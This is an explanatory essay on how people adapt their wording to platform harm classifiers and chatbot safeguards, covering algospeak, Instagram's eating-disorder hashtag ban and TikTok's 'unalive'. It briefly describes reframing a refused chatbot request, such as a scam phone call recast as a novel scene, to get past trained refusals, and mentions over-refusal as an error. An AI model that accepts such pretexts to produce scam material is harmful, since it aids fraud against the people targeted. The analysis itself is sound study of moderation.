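# Algospeak and reframed chatbot requests: how people adapt to automated harm classifiers

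## What harm classifiers detect and how people adapt to them

Social media platforms and chatbot companies use software called harm classifiers to enforce their rules about dangerous or abusive material. A harm classifier decides whether text, sound or images fall under a harm category, which is a type of conduct that a written policy prohibits or restricts, such as promoting self-harm. Conduct means what a person does with words, such as threatening, recruiting or seeking help, rather than the words themselves. People who expect a classifier to act against them often change their wording, but their conduct may stay the same.

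People can reword a post or request without changing its purpose. For example, a woman posting a video about her brother's suicide might change her caption from "he killed himself" to "he unalived himself" because she worries that the platform will hide the video. Someone else might ask a chatbot to write a scam phone call, get a refusal, and then ask for the same call as a scene in a novel. This person may have been writing a novel all along without thinking to mention it, or may be a swindler with a cover story.

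A harm classifier tracks the conduct its designers meant it to detect if it flags that conduct, passes other things, and keeps doing both as people adapt. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a classifier can do very well on last year's posts and fail on this year's.

### Concept, policy and detector

People arguing about moderation tend to confuse a concept, a policy and a piece of software that share a name. The concept of hate speech is whatever people have in mind when they call something hateful, and its boundaries are vague. A platform's hate speech policy is a text that settles unclear cases so that thousands of reviewers can apply it consistently. The detector's behaviour is the set of things the software flags, whether or not anyone intended it to flag them.

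A small case shows how far apart these can drift. Twitch, a video-streaming platform, treats "cracker" as a slur. Lodane Erisian, a community manager for Twitch creators, told the journalist Taylor Lorenz that people now had to say "saltines" when they were talking about actual crackers. As Lorenz (2022), in *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*, reported, some users avoid words altogether because of a second meaning. No concept of hatred covers biscuits, and it is hard to imagine a policy that does. The word is a proxy: a detectable feature that stands in for conduct the classifier cannot observe. (Whether Twitch's software ever punished anyone for a biscuit is a separate matter. Erisian's remark is evidence of what users believed.)

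A classifier that relies on a proxy for harm can miss harmful content and remove harmless content. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images. The first is a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar along the top, which changes the pixels but not the false claim. The third looks almost identical to the first, but two small word changes have made the headline true. Software that compares how images look is liable to let the screenshot through and remove the accurate headline.

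A company can also change its detector without changing its policy. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began moving to more advanced AI systems for enforcement, it stressed in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its written standards would not change. The rules users face in practice may still change suddenly, because the detector is what they encounter.

### How companies build a detector

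To build a classifier, a platform usually has reviewers read posts and decide whether each one breaks a rule. At Meta, reviewers also mark which policy a post violates, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes these labels as data for improving the detection software. Engineers then train a model on the labelled posts so that its outputs match the reviewers' decisions as closely as possible. They hope its outputs will also match what reviewers would decide about posts that nobody has labelled.

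The classifier outputs a prediction, typically a score for how likely a post is to violate the policy. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If most of the self-harm posts in the training data contain the word "suicide", the classifier will give that word a high weight, even in posts by bereaved people.

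Meta's software learns fastest about wording it already catches. Reviewers' decisions feed back into its training, and those reviewers work on posts that users have reported or the software has already detected. If a post uses new code words that the software misses, and no user reports it, it won't reach a reviewer this way, so the software learns nothing from it.

Newer detectors take the written policy as input. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a policy and a piece of content together and reason about whether the policy covers the content, so a company can rewrite a rule without retraining anything. This brings what the detector flags closer to what the policy prohibits, but the two still differ. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger of the two models got 46.3% of test items right when it had to apply several policies at once, and an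 internal OpenAI tool got 52.2%. This was a harsh standard, because one wrong label under any policy failed the whole item. OpenAI also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still beat the model that reasoned from the policy.

Models have improved a good deal since then, so those scores are probably out of date. But even a model that applied the policy flawlessly could not tell the novelist from the swindler if both sent the same text, because it would have only the text to go on.

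### The two layers in a chatbot

Social platforms run classifiers on what people have already written. Chatbot companies can also apply their policies to the chatbot's side of the conversation. They train the model to decline certain requests, and they run separate classifiers on what the user types and what the model produces.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes both layers for its chatbot, Claude. During training, Claude learns to refuse help with harmful illegal activities and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive topic from an attempt to cause harm. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, partly so that Claude would not refuse outright to talk about self-harm or misread the intentions of the person raising it. The classifiers are also Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation during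 the conversation. When one flags a conversation, the system can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

OpenAI runs its classifiers in two stages in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast models flag nearly everything close to the subject, and a slower reasoning model then examines what they flagged. In some launches, this safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power involved.

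Traditional classifiers and trained refusals respond differently to rewording. A traditional classifier returns a score, and engineers can adjust the threshold. A trained refusal has no such threshold, since the model generates it as text, and it depends on everything in the conversation, including what users say about who they are and why they are asking. This sensitivity is desirable because context often settles whether a request is innocent, but it also means that an unverifiable statement of purpose can change the result. When a chatbot refuses a request that the company's own policy allows, the error is called over-refusal, and it is the counterpart of wrongly deleting a post.

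### Algospeak and request reframing

Algospeak is wording altered or substituted to get past moderation software while remaining understandable to people. Merriam-Webster's entry *algospeak* derives the word from "algorithm" and "-speak" and dates its first appearance online to about 2021. Wilton (2025), in the Wordorigins.org entry *algospeak*, found an earlier use in a tweet from May 2016, but the tweet was about "filter bubbles", in which recommendation software tends to show people more of what they already like, so it looks like an independent coinage with a different sense.

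Lorenz's Washington Post article of 8 April 2022 brought the word "algospeak" to a general audience. Urban Dictionary, a user-written reference site, gained an entry the same day. Within days, *Algospeak* (2022), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, repeated the definition and noted that the blog's earlier posts on censorship had mostly concerned the Chinese internet.

The practice is much older than its name. Lorenz mentions the "leetspeak" of early chat rooms, which swapped letters for digits to get past word filters, and the code words people use under repressive governments. Her examples from 2022 include "SA" for "sexual assault", "leg booty" for LGBTQ and "accountant" for "sex worker". Most of the people she describes wanted to discuss health, sexuality or grief without losing their audience. Others had worse reasons, such as the anti-vaccine groups on Facebook that had renamed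 themselves "dance party" and "dinner party".

The form of a substitution is therefore weak evidence of what the person using it is doing. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that Black users on TikTok invent spellings and emoji codes to talk about racism, and that people with racist views may use the same devices. The platforms these linguists discuss publish no list of words to avoid, so users guess, and many alter harmless words just in case. These guesses are folk theories, which are shared and mostly untested beliefs about how a platform's software works.

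Request reframing, the chatbot user's counterpart to algospeak, means presenting a request under another stated purpose, such as fiction or research, so that the chatbot answers it. Unlike algospeak, which removes the feature that the classifier relied on, reframing adds a claim about the request's purpose, and that claim may be true. A nurse who mentions her job after a refusal gives the chatbot better information than it had before, but an impostor can make the same claim to mislead it.

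Computer scientists study this kind of adaptation mathematically under the name strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, and the classifications must then change too.

### How adaptation can look like improvement

Recall and precision measure a classifier's errors. Recall is the share of all prohibited conduct that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited conduct.

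An invented example shows how recall and precision change when people adapt. Of 100,000 posts on a platform, 1,000 promote self-harm. The classifier flags 800 of these, along with 990 harmless posts, perhaps because their authors mention suicide while mourning or offering help. Recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%.

Now half of each group changes its wording. The classifier catches 80% of the 500 unchanged harmful posts (400) and 10% of the 500 reworded ones (50). Of the 990 harmless posts it used to flag, 495 are reworded, and all of those pass.

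| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 800 | 450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990 | 495 |
| Harmful posts missed | 200 | 550 |
| Recall | 80% | 45% |
| Precision | 45% | 48% |

The classifier now misses more than half of the conduct it is meant to detect, but a company that checks only flagged posts would see apparent improvement. Flags have dropped from 1,790 to 945, which makes self-harm promotion look less common. Wrongful flags have halved, so complaints have probably fallen too, and precision has risen by three points.

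When people adapt, precision rises if the number of harmful posts flagged falls by a smaller proportion than the number of harmless posts flagged. Here, those numbers fall by 44% and 50%, so precision rises. If 70% of the harmful posts had changed their wording, with everything else the same, the classifier would have caught 310 of them, and precision would have dropped to 39%. Because precision can rise or fall while recall drops sharply, a company that tracks only precision can't tell that its classifier is missing more harmful posts.

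This matters because precision is easier to measure than recall. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people check samples of content it has already acted on. These samples exclude posts that the software missed. The "proactive rate", another popular figure, also excludes them. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6%. The denominator is the hate speech Facebook removed, which could be most of the hate speech on the site or very little of it, so the rate does not measure recall, though it is easily mistaken for it. Facebook acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

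To learn about misses, a company has to look at material that nobody flagged. The standard measure is prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, defines it as the fraction of user views on a given day that went to content violating a given policy. According to the study, violations are often rare and human labelling is costly. On the invented platform, for example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about two harmful ones before the change of wording and five or six after it, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

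Measured prevalence also depends on the people doing the labelling. If a reviewer does not recognise a code word, the post is counted as harmless and left out of the figure. Changes in labelling can also change the figure even when the posts stay the same. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed this largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

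### What a threshold trades off

For a given detector, higher recall usually means lower precision. Lowering the threshold catches more of the prohibited conduct but also flags more innocent posts, and raising it does the reverse. Meta said in 2022 that software that is too aggressive removes millions of harmless posts, while software that is not aggressive enough misses trivially altered copies of prohibited content.

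Meta deliberately moved towards fewer removals in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech. It later described "more targeted deployment of automated systems", with enforcement concentrated on illegal activity and severe violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that reducing mistakes was a main justification, but overstated the change by describing it as an end to proactive moderation. Still, switching off a detector for some category is equivalent to raising its threshold until it flags nothing, which eliminates its wrongful removals but also means it misses every violation in that category.

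At least at first, the results roughly fit the trade-off. Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, though Engadget noted that it did not explain how it calculated the figure. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed in part to its effort to reduce mistakes.

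Later in the year Meta published its first worldwide estimate of precision, which was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so that could still be up to a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

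Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. This is true of the number of mistakes, which Meta tracks separately in *False Positive Volume* (2025). It is not quite enough to dismiss the precision figures, because precision is the proportion of removals that were correct, and it would stay level if Meta had cut correct and mistaken removals by the same percentage. But precision should also rise when a company acts only on the clearest cases, so a high figure cannot show that the detector has become better at distinguishing harmful conduct from harmless conduct.

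The prevalence series does not settle the matter either. Violent content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, about three times its level before the January 2025 change. Meta altered its labelling practice in between and attributed the most recent rise to world events, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from looser enforcement.

A better detector can ease the trade-off between recall and precision by raising both. In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its newer AI systems found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also expects these systems to keep up with changes in regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. These results are encouraging, but the timing favoured the new systems, because the people who wrote those posts had adapted to the old system and had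 not yet had a chance to adapt to the new ones.

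## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags, 2012 to 2014

In April 2012 Instagram banned the promotion of self-harm, in which it included eating disorders. It threatened to disable any account "encouraging or urging users to embrace anorexia, bulimia, or other eating disorders". People who wanted to raise awareness, support each other or recover could still post. The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012) reported that Instagram had also made several hashtags unsearchable, including "thinspiration" and "proanorexia".

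A hashtag is a word that users attach to a post so that other people can find it by searching. Instagram had prohibited the promotion of eating disorders, and it used hashtags as a proxy for promotion. A list of blocked hashtags is about the simplest harm classifier there is, since it has no score or threshold and checks one feature that the user can change in a second.

Gerrard (2018) explains the reasons for choosing such a crude tool in *Beyond the hashtag*. Users had already sorted the material by labelling their own posts, while software was bad at judging photographs and human reviewers had only seconds for each one. When the photo site Flickr introduced automatic labels in 2015, its software tagged pictures of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". The photographs were also ambiguous. One person might post a picture of a thin woman to encourage starvation and another might post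 it to encourage exercise, and a reviewer would struggle to tell the difference without a caption or tag.

### The 672 variants

The best-known study of how users responded is *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues at Georgia Tech. They analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 by what is usually called the "pro-eating-disorder" community, people who treated eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness. They started with 17 tags that Instagram had moderated. Searches for some of these tags returned nothing, while searches for the others showed an advisory about the content before the user could continue to the posts.

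Chancellor and colleagues searched their collection for altered spellings of the 17 tags and grouped each one under the original it resembled. They counted 672 variants, an average of about 40 per tag. One of them, "thyghgapp", appears in the paper's title. Edit distance, a standard measure of how much a spelling has changed, is the number of single letters someone must add, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Thyghgapp" is two edits from "thighgap", because a "y" replaces the "i" and there is an extra "p". The variants became more elaborate over the period.

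Posts with the variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Variants of the tags that carried an advisory grew by 22%. Few people used both variants and originals. Judging by the other tags on the same posts, the variants appeared alongside more self-harm content.

### Whether the ban made things worse

Georgia Tech titled its press release *Banning words on Instagram doesn't help* (2016), and Wired headlined its story *Instagram's pro-anorexia ban made the problem worse*. Wired's claim is much stronger than the finding that people respelled their tags. It depends on what would have happened without a ban, and Chancellor and colleagues had no unmoderated group for comparison. Instagram was growing quickly in these years, so use of most tags was probably rising. If misspellings of ordinary dieting tags, which Instagram had left alone, also grew by 22%,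 the ban would explain none of the growth in the variants.

The higher engagement on posts with respelled tags could also come from the way Instagram enforced the ban. Users could still put a banned tag on a post, but nobody could find the post by searching for that tag. Suppose a typical post gets 40 likes, 8 of them from strangers who found it through a search. With the search blocked, a post with the original tag would get 32 likes, while a post with a new spelling, which still appears in searches, would get 40. That is 25% more, well inside the reported range, without any increase in people's interest in the material. The tags under an advisory allow a partial check because people could still search for them, though the warning presumably put some people off as well.

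The count of 672 is also too high as a measure of evasion, because the paper's table includes foreign words for anorexia and ordinary inflections of the English word. Someone who tags a post in Polish because they speak Polish isn't evading the ban. These entries could distort the other results too. Polish and English speakers would mostly use different tags even without the ban, which would help explain why so few people used both variants and originals.

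That small overlap doesn't fit well with the simplest account, in which the ban pushed people from one spelling to another. If many people had switched, many accounts would appear in both groups, first with the original tag and later with a variant. People may have come back under new names. Gerrard found users who announced a backup account or mentioned that they had lost an earlier one. But the variants may also have attracted different people from the start, in which case the engagement comparison is between two populations and shows little about how either of them changed.

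The self-harm result may also have a mundane explanation. One of the 17 original tags was an ambiguous code phrase that Gerrard, citing work by Moreno and colleagues, lists as a tag for self-injury rather than eating disorders. If variants of this tag made up a larger share of all variant posts than the original tag did of all original posts, self-harm content would look more common among the variants even if no community had changed.

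Still, people were evading the ban. "Thyghgapp" is hard to type by accident, and ordinary typing errors would not become more elaborate year after year. Models of strategic behaviour predict similar behaviour when the feature that a classifier checks takes no effort to change. The study does not show whether promotion of eating disorders increased overall. That would require counting posts under the original tags, posts under the variants and untagged posts, both before and after the ban.

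### Posts without tags

Instagram had restricted searches for tags but still let people search for accounts by name or profile description, which is how Gerrard found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. Only 561 of the 1,612 posts she examined from the public accounts had a hashtag. On the blogging site Tumblr, she followed topics related to eating disorders and looked at the blogs it recommended, where 218 of 1,000 posts had a hashtag. About 70% of the posts across both sites had none, so a researcher collecting posts by hashtag or a platform moderating by hashtag would have missed them.

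Gerrard thinks users had given up tags because they knew platforms were watching them. That is plausible, but she had no count from before 2012 and none for ordinary accounts, many of which don't bother with tags either. Her way of finding people may also matter, because someone who announces an interest in a profile has less need to repeat it on every post.

Instead of tags, people relied on signals that take longer to read. Some profiles listed a current weight and a target weight, as fitness accounts do, but with a lower target. Others used a particular style of black-and-white photography. Many included a disclaimer such as "not-pro-anything", which Gerrard reads as a message to moderators, though it could sometimes be sincere. She stresses that material encouraging an eating disorder often appears beside posts about recovery, and doubts that anyone can police the subject systematically.

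Meanwhile, the platforms' recommendation software undermined their bans. Gerrard posted nothing, followed no users and liked no posts, yet Pinterest, another image-sharing site, emailed her pro-eating-disorder material almost daily. When she followed the topic "bulimia" on Tumblr, she received an automatic message that "all the best things about bulimia" would now appear on her dashboard. The message appeared directly below a public service announcement offering support.

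Recommendation software can connect posts through what people view and save, so it does not need the tag. The companies could therefore still find similar material after users changed the wording, and they were using that ability to show people more of it.

Gerrard also offers the best defence of the ban. She found that it mostly succeeded in restricting access through tag searches, and she suspects it was meant to protect people who were curious but not yet involved. Members of an established network have little use for search. If so, the right test is how many newcomers found the network before and after April 2012, which neither Gerrard nor Chancellor and colleagues measured.

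### When pictures and sound carry the meaning

The move to short video has made words an even weaker proxy for harmful content. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video of an empty bowl, set to a slow song about wanting a perfect body, with the on-screen text "breakfast". Its description has a single tag with an innocent everyday meaning and a second meaning within the pro-eating-disorder community. Each part is harmless on its own, and blocking the tag would also block everyone who uses it in the ordinary sense.

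The references also change. Shaveet and colleagues describe imagery from Korean pop music that had little to do with eating disorders before the early 2020s and has since become common in this material. They propose to keep collecting and labelling new videos, with people in recovery explaining what the references mean and clinicians judging whether the videos promote an eating disorder. The project is still a plan and a prototype, with no results yet to show that the labels can keep up with new references.

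A small dataset from the same group gives some idea of the difficulty. Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury, in *EDTT*, collected 60 TikTok videos by searching for known terms. To catch videos with little or no text, they also opened two new accounts, spent a week searching for tags and liking the results, and then collected 60 more videos from TikTok's recommendations. They checked all 120 against the criteria of a clinical interview for eating disorders. They dropped nine because they could not agree on how to label them, and lost another 26 because TikTok had taken them down.

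So TikTok was catching some of this material after it was posted. The nine disagreements show that even careful human judges do not always know what falls inside the category, and a detector trained on their labels can't be expected to do better on those videos. The dataset can't show how common wordless videos are, because half of it came from a method designed to find them.

Software that analyses pictures, sound and text together should do better than a list of words. Chu, Pawar and colleagues tested this in *BigTokDetect* on a related problem, videos that promote an obsession with being muscular. Psychiatrists labelled more than 2,200 of them. Combining the inputs improved detection by 5 to 15 percent, and the video images were the most informative. That fits the example of the empty bowl, where the words convey very little of the meaning. As with Meta's early tests, though, nobody had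 yet had a chance to adapt to the detector.

### Platforms with stricter and looser moderation

In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) found clear differences between strict and lax platforms, which suggests that banning words does more than produce new ones. They compared 2.6 million posts from Twitter (now X), 178,000 from the discussion site Reddit and nearly 15,000 videos from TikTok, all on eating disorders, dieting, fitness or body image. TikTok blocked searches for some pro-anorexia terms and sent people to mental health resources. Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018. Twitter did far less, and in March 2023 a search there for a term used by the pro-anorexia community still brought up posts encouraging people to restrict their food.

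Lerman and colleagues mapped who retweeted whom on Twitter and identified groups whose members mostly retweeted each other. They then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarise 200 posts from each group. Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders and had little contact with the other groups. By the paper's counts, these four had about 85,000 of the 557,000 users in the collection and wrote roughly 40% of the tweets. On Reddit, the forums about eating disorders had many links to forums on fitness, weight loss and mental health. On TikTok, the tags clustered around recovery and accepting one's body.

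Some of the TikTok tags were misspelled, apparently to get past moderation, and they led to videos about recovery. The spelling was a sign of evasion, and the conduct was something that platforms say they want to allow. (The same thing happens with "unalive", the next case.)

Lerman and colleagues conclude that moderation can reduce harmful content without destroying the support people find in these communities. On both Twitter and Reddit, posts about eating disorders tended to be sad, fearful or angry, and the replies tended to be warmer, so people still received warmer replies on the site with stricter moderation. This is the best evidence against the view that moderation achieves nothing, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution.

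The most serious problem is how they collected the data. They searched TikTok with the same keywords they used on Twitter, and they read the videos' descriptions but didn't examine the videos themselves. People promoting eating disorders have the strongest reason to avoid well-known words that a platform blocks. A keyword search will therefore find the recovery videos but miss much of the content promoting eating disorders, so the platform will seem to have less of it than it does. The search would probably have missed Shaveet and colleagues' example of the empty bowl, which had an innocent tag.

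The Reddit data raise a different doubt because they begin in 2019, after the ban on the worst forums, and some of those forums' former members may have moved to Twitter. If so, Reddit's improvement and Twitter's trouble would partly reflect the same people moving from one platform to the other.

What people post also differs from what they see, as Lerman and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a study by Griffiths and colleagues, *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (2024), which compared the feeds of people with and without an eating disorder. According to Shaveet and colleagues' summary, TikTok delivered over 4,000% more pro-eating-disorder videos to those who had one. A platform can have fairly little harmful material and still concentrate it on the people most at risk.

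The Twitter result is harder to dismiss because it rests on observed content rather than missing content. Where well-known tags still worked, large groups openly promoted eating disorders and anyone could find them. This does not contradict Chancellor and colleagues, who compared spellings within one moderated platform and had no lightly moderated platform for comparison. A ban could fail to deter a community's committed members and still keep the community smaller than it would otherwise be.

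### What happened to the conduct

People went on encouraging each other to starve after 2012, using new spellings, profiles and later video. No one has shown whether they did so more or less than before. The ban's most likely effect was to make the material harder for outsiders to find by searching, at least until recommendation software gave them another way to find it. Lerman and colleagues say they have no evidence that joining these conversations causes eating disorders or worsens existing ones, so even a reliable count of posts would not show how much harm a ban prevents.

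Platforms have since relied less on blocking alone. Chancellor suggested in 2016 that Instagram make the tags searchable again and put links to organisations that offer help on the results page. Meta announced in *How We're Supporting People Affected by Eating Disorders and Negative Body Image* (2021) that searches for eating-disorder content would bring up more expert-backed resources. An offer of help has an advantage over a block because someone who sees it by mistake loses very little and has no particular reason to invent a new spelling.

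Removal is riskier for people who are recovering or trying to help. Feuston, Taylor and Piper spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders about their experience of moderation for *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020). Lerman and colleagues cite the paper as a warning that very strict rules can silence personal accounts and take away support.

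Two cases from 2025 show how this can happen without any banned tag. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes both in its summary, *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025). One Instagram user had described living through an eating disorder, and Meta's software flagged the post more than two years after it went up. Another, who identified as a mental health professional, had posted a series of images on how to talk about thin people's bodies, with examples of hurtful remarks and kinder alternatives. The software flagged the third image, and the reviewer saw it without the rest of the series. Meta removed the image, gave the user a severe strike and barred them from live broadcasts and advertising for 30 days.

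Meta's policy explicitly allowed people to share their experiences and raise awareness. The company reversed both decisions after the Board took up the cases. The Board later overturned the original removals and said users should be able to explain a post's context when they appeal.

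## "Unalive" and the words TikTok users believe are banned

"Unalive" can mean "dead", "kill" or "suicide". The linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book about algospeak, told the Illinois public radio station WILL that the word came from a 2013 Spider-Man meme and resurfaced in a 2018 meme about the game Roblox. People on TikTok then began using it seriously, to tell their own stories about mental health and share resources. WBUR (2026), a Boston station, also traced the word from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to those communities. Like the misspelled recovery tags, it often appears in posts that platforms say they want to allow.

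Aleksic also told WILL that people needed the word because TikTok suppresses videos that say "kill". Many users believe this, but TikTok denies it. Such a filter would penalise a bereaved brother for using the same word as a man making threats. If there is no such filter, people have changed how they talk about death unnecessarily.

### What creators reported

In June 2022, three researchers in the United States compiled 70 algospeak terms from news stories and social media posts. They searched TikTok for each term, looked for people who used it in its coded sense, and wrote to 198 of them. Nineteen agreed to an interview. They were 19 to 32 years old, mostly white and American, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their topics included sex education, books, comedy, race and pole dancing.

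Most of them complained that the software didn't account for context. A creator who taught people about sexual assault wrote the word "harassment" on a video, and TikTok removed it as harassment or bullying. The creator said the video stayed up when the word was partly censored. Most also thought removals were random, and one lost a video over a joke about a sculpture in Chicago. They also thought the software was inaccurate. For example, TikTok removed a sex educator's anatomical diagram but left explicit videos up.

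Several creators thought the software was biased against Black, gay or disabled people. One creator who posts about race said that videos using a racist slur usually stayed up, while videos that discussed the problem without using the slur came down. A classifier could become biased without anyone intending it, for example if the word "lesbian" appeared mostly in pornographic posts in its training data.

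The complaint that moderation is random is hard to reconcile with another common belief, that TikTok keeps a secret list of banned words. A list would give the same word the same result every time. Software that scores a whole video and acts above a threshold would look much more erratic, because a small change in lighting or wording could move a borderline video across that threshold.

Nearly all of the creators thought algospeak helped, and one put it at 90% effective. They may be right, but their experience is weak evidence because TikTok removes only about 0.4% of videos. Even a creator who loses videos at ten times that rate will keep 96% of new ones. Someone who starts writing "seggs" for "sex" after a removal and then loses no videos for a month will naturally credit the spelling, though they probably wouldn't have lost any that month anyway. The low removal rate doesn't explain every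 case, because some creators described repeated removals that stopped only when they changed their wording.

The researchers chose people who already used algospeak, which excluded anyone who says "suicide" on TikTok without difficulty. They also left out videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, to protect themselves and the participants. That was reasonable, but the interviews therefore cannot show how much algospeak conceals conduct that TikTok's rules prohibit.

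### Code words that TikTok has learned

The researchers found no videos for three of the 70 terms: "sewer slide" (which sounds like "suicide"), a longer version of the same pun, and "ouid" (for "weed"). TikTok instead showed a reminder of its guidelines or the number of a crisis line, so by mid-2022 the platform had already connected these code words with their meanings.

Many of the creators had noticed this. A sex educator expected the software to eventually recognize that "seggs" meant sex. But software can recognize a code word without detecting why the speaker is using it. If TikTok treats "sewer slide" exactly as it treats "suicide", it will catch people who use the term to mourn as well as people who use it to promote suicide, and the mourners will again have a reason to invent another word.

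"Unalive" still brought up videos, including one about suicide awareness. TikTok is unlikely to have missed the most famous code word on its platform. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) asks why TikTok had not suppressed the word if it really wanted to limit videos about murder.

This argument works well against the idea that TikTok suppresses death as a subject, but less well against the idea that its software reacts to the word "kill". People who make threats often write "kill" and probably seldom write "unalive". A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions could therefore give "kill" some weight and "unalive" almost none. The software would then let "unalive" through because the people who use it are mostly harmless, and this would not be an error. Nobody outside TikTok knows whether this happens.

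### How people form the words

Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that creators alter spelling, sound, word structure and meaning, and also use gestures. PBS, explaining their work, gives the example of replacing the "s" in "lesbian" with a dollar sign. Lorenz reported that TikTok's text-to-speech voice read that spelling as "le dollar bean". People then started using the mispronunciation as a word. "Seggs" replaces the "ks" sound at the end of "sex" with the similar "gz". "Corn" rhymes with "porn" and has the advantage of an emoji. One interviewed creator mentioned a bent wrist as a sign for "gay", which leaves no text to search.

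Calhoun and Fawcett compare algospeak to an avoidance register, a special vocabulary that speakers use when custom forbids the ordinary words, as some languages require in front of certain in-laws. The comparison is apt, except that TikTok users, unlike these speakers, have to guess which words to avoid.

Some creators wrote "fake body" on videos in which they wore few clothes, hoping that the software would not count the videos as nudity. The phrase makes a false statement about the picture instead of hiding a word from the software, as "seggs" does, so it is more like a reframed chatbot request than like other algospeak. The creators who used it were confident that it worked but presented no test of it.

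People also alter words for reasons unrelated to moderation. Calhoun and Fawcett found the habit spreading to posts at little risk of moderation, where people used it to joke, make a social comment or show political sympathy. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (mxeddie, 2025) summarises a survey of why TikTok users do it. The main reason was to post about subjects they believed the platform moderated, but for some groups, particularly Black users, it was also a chance to be creative with language. So a count of altered words, like the large one from Chinese film-recap videos in the next case, will include some that were not meant to evade anything.

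### What the platforms deny and what they have done

YouTube told the BBC that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok said much the same. All three say they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules, and that they always tell the user when they do.

The denial may be accurate, but a trained classifier can weight a word so heavily that the effect is nearly the same as a ban. The company might not know which words are affected.

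The companies' record also gives users reason to doubt them. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying that it no longer used. In 2023 it admitted that staff could use a "heating" button to make chosen videos go viral. Investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram restricted Palestinian users and content after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Meta conceded mistakes but denied deliberately suppressing anyone. Meta also openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025.

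These episodes show that platforms do reduce the reach of particular people and subjects, sometimes secretly, but they are much weaker evidence that platforms penalize specific words. The closest example is a 2019 lawsuit in which LGBTQ+ creators claimed that YouTube had withdrawn advertising from videos containing words such as "gay" and "trans". The court dismissed the case, and YouTube denies ever having had such a policy.

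Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day. Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man", but found that much of his audience no longer knew whom he meant. TikTok did not comment on the removals, which may have had nothing to do with Epstein's name.

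The BBC reported that in August 2025, thousands of people posted about a fictional music festival in Los Angeles as code for protests against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They expected platforms to bury the news if they called it a protest. Aleksic saw no evidence that platforms were doing so. He said TikTok limits clusters of very political videos but generally allows coverage of protests.

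The "music festival" videos then did better than ordinary videos about the protests. According to Aleksic, viewers engaged with them because they enjoyed being in on the secret, and the recommendation software spread what people engaged with. Users who compared the two concluded that the platforms were suppressing the ordinary videos, when the code word itself had caused the difference.

### Testing for suppression

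A platform might suppress a word such as "killed", a subject such as death, or one side of an argument. Only the suppression of words would give users a lasting reason to say "unalive", because a platform suppressing the whole subject would soon suppress the new word too. Most tests, however, check whether platforms suppress subjects or sides of an argument.

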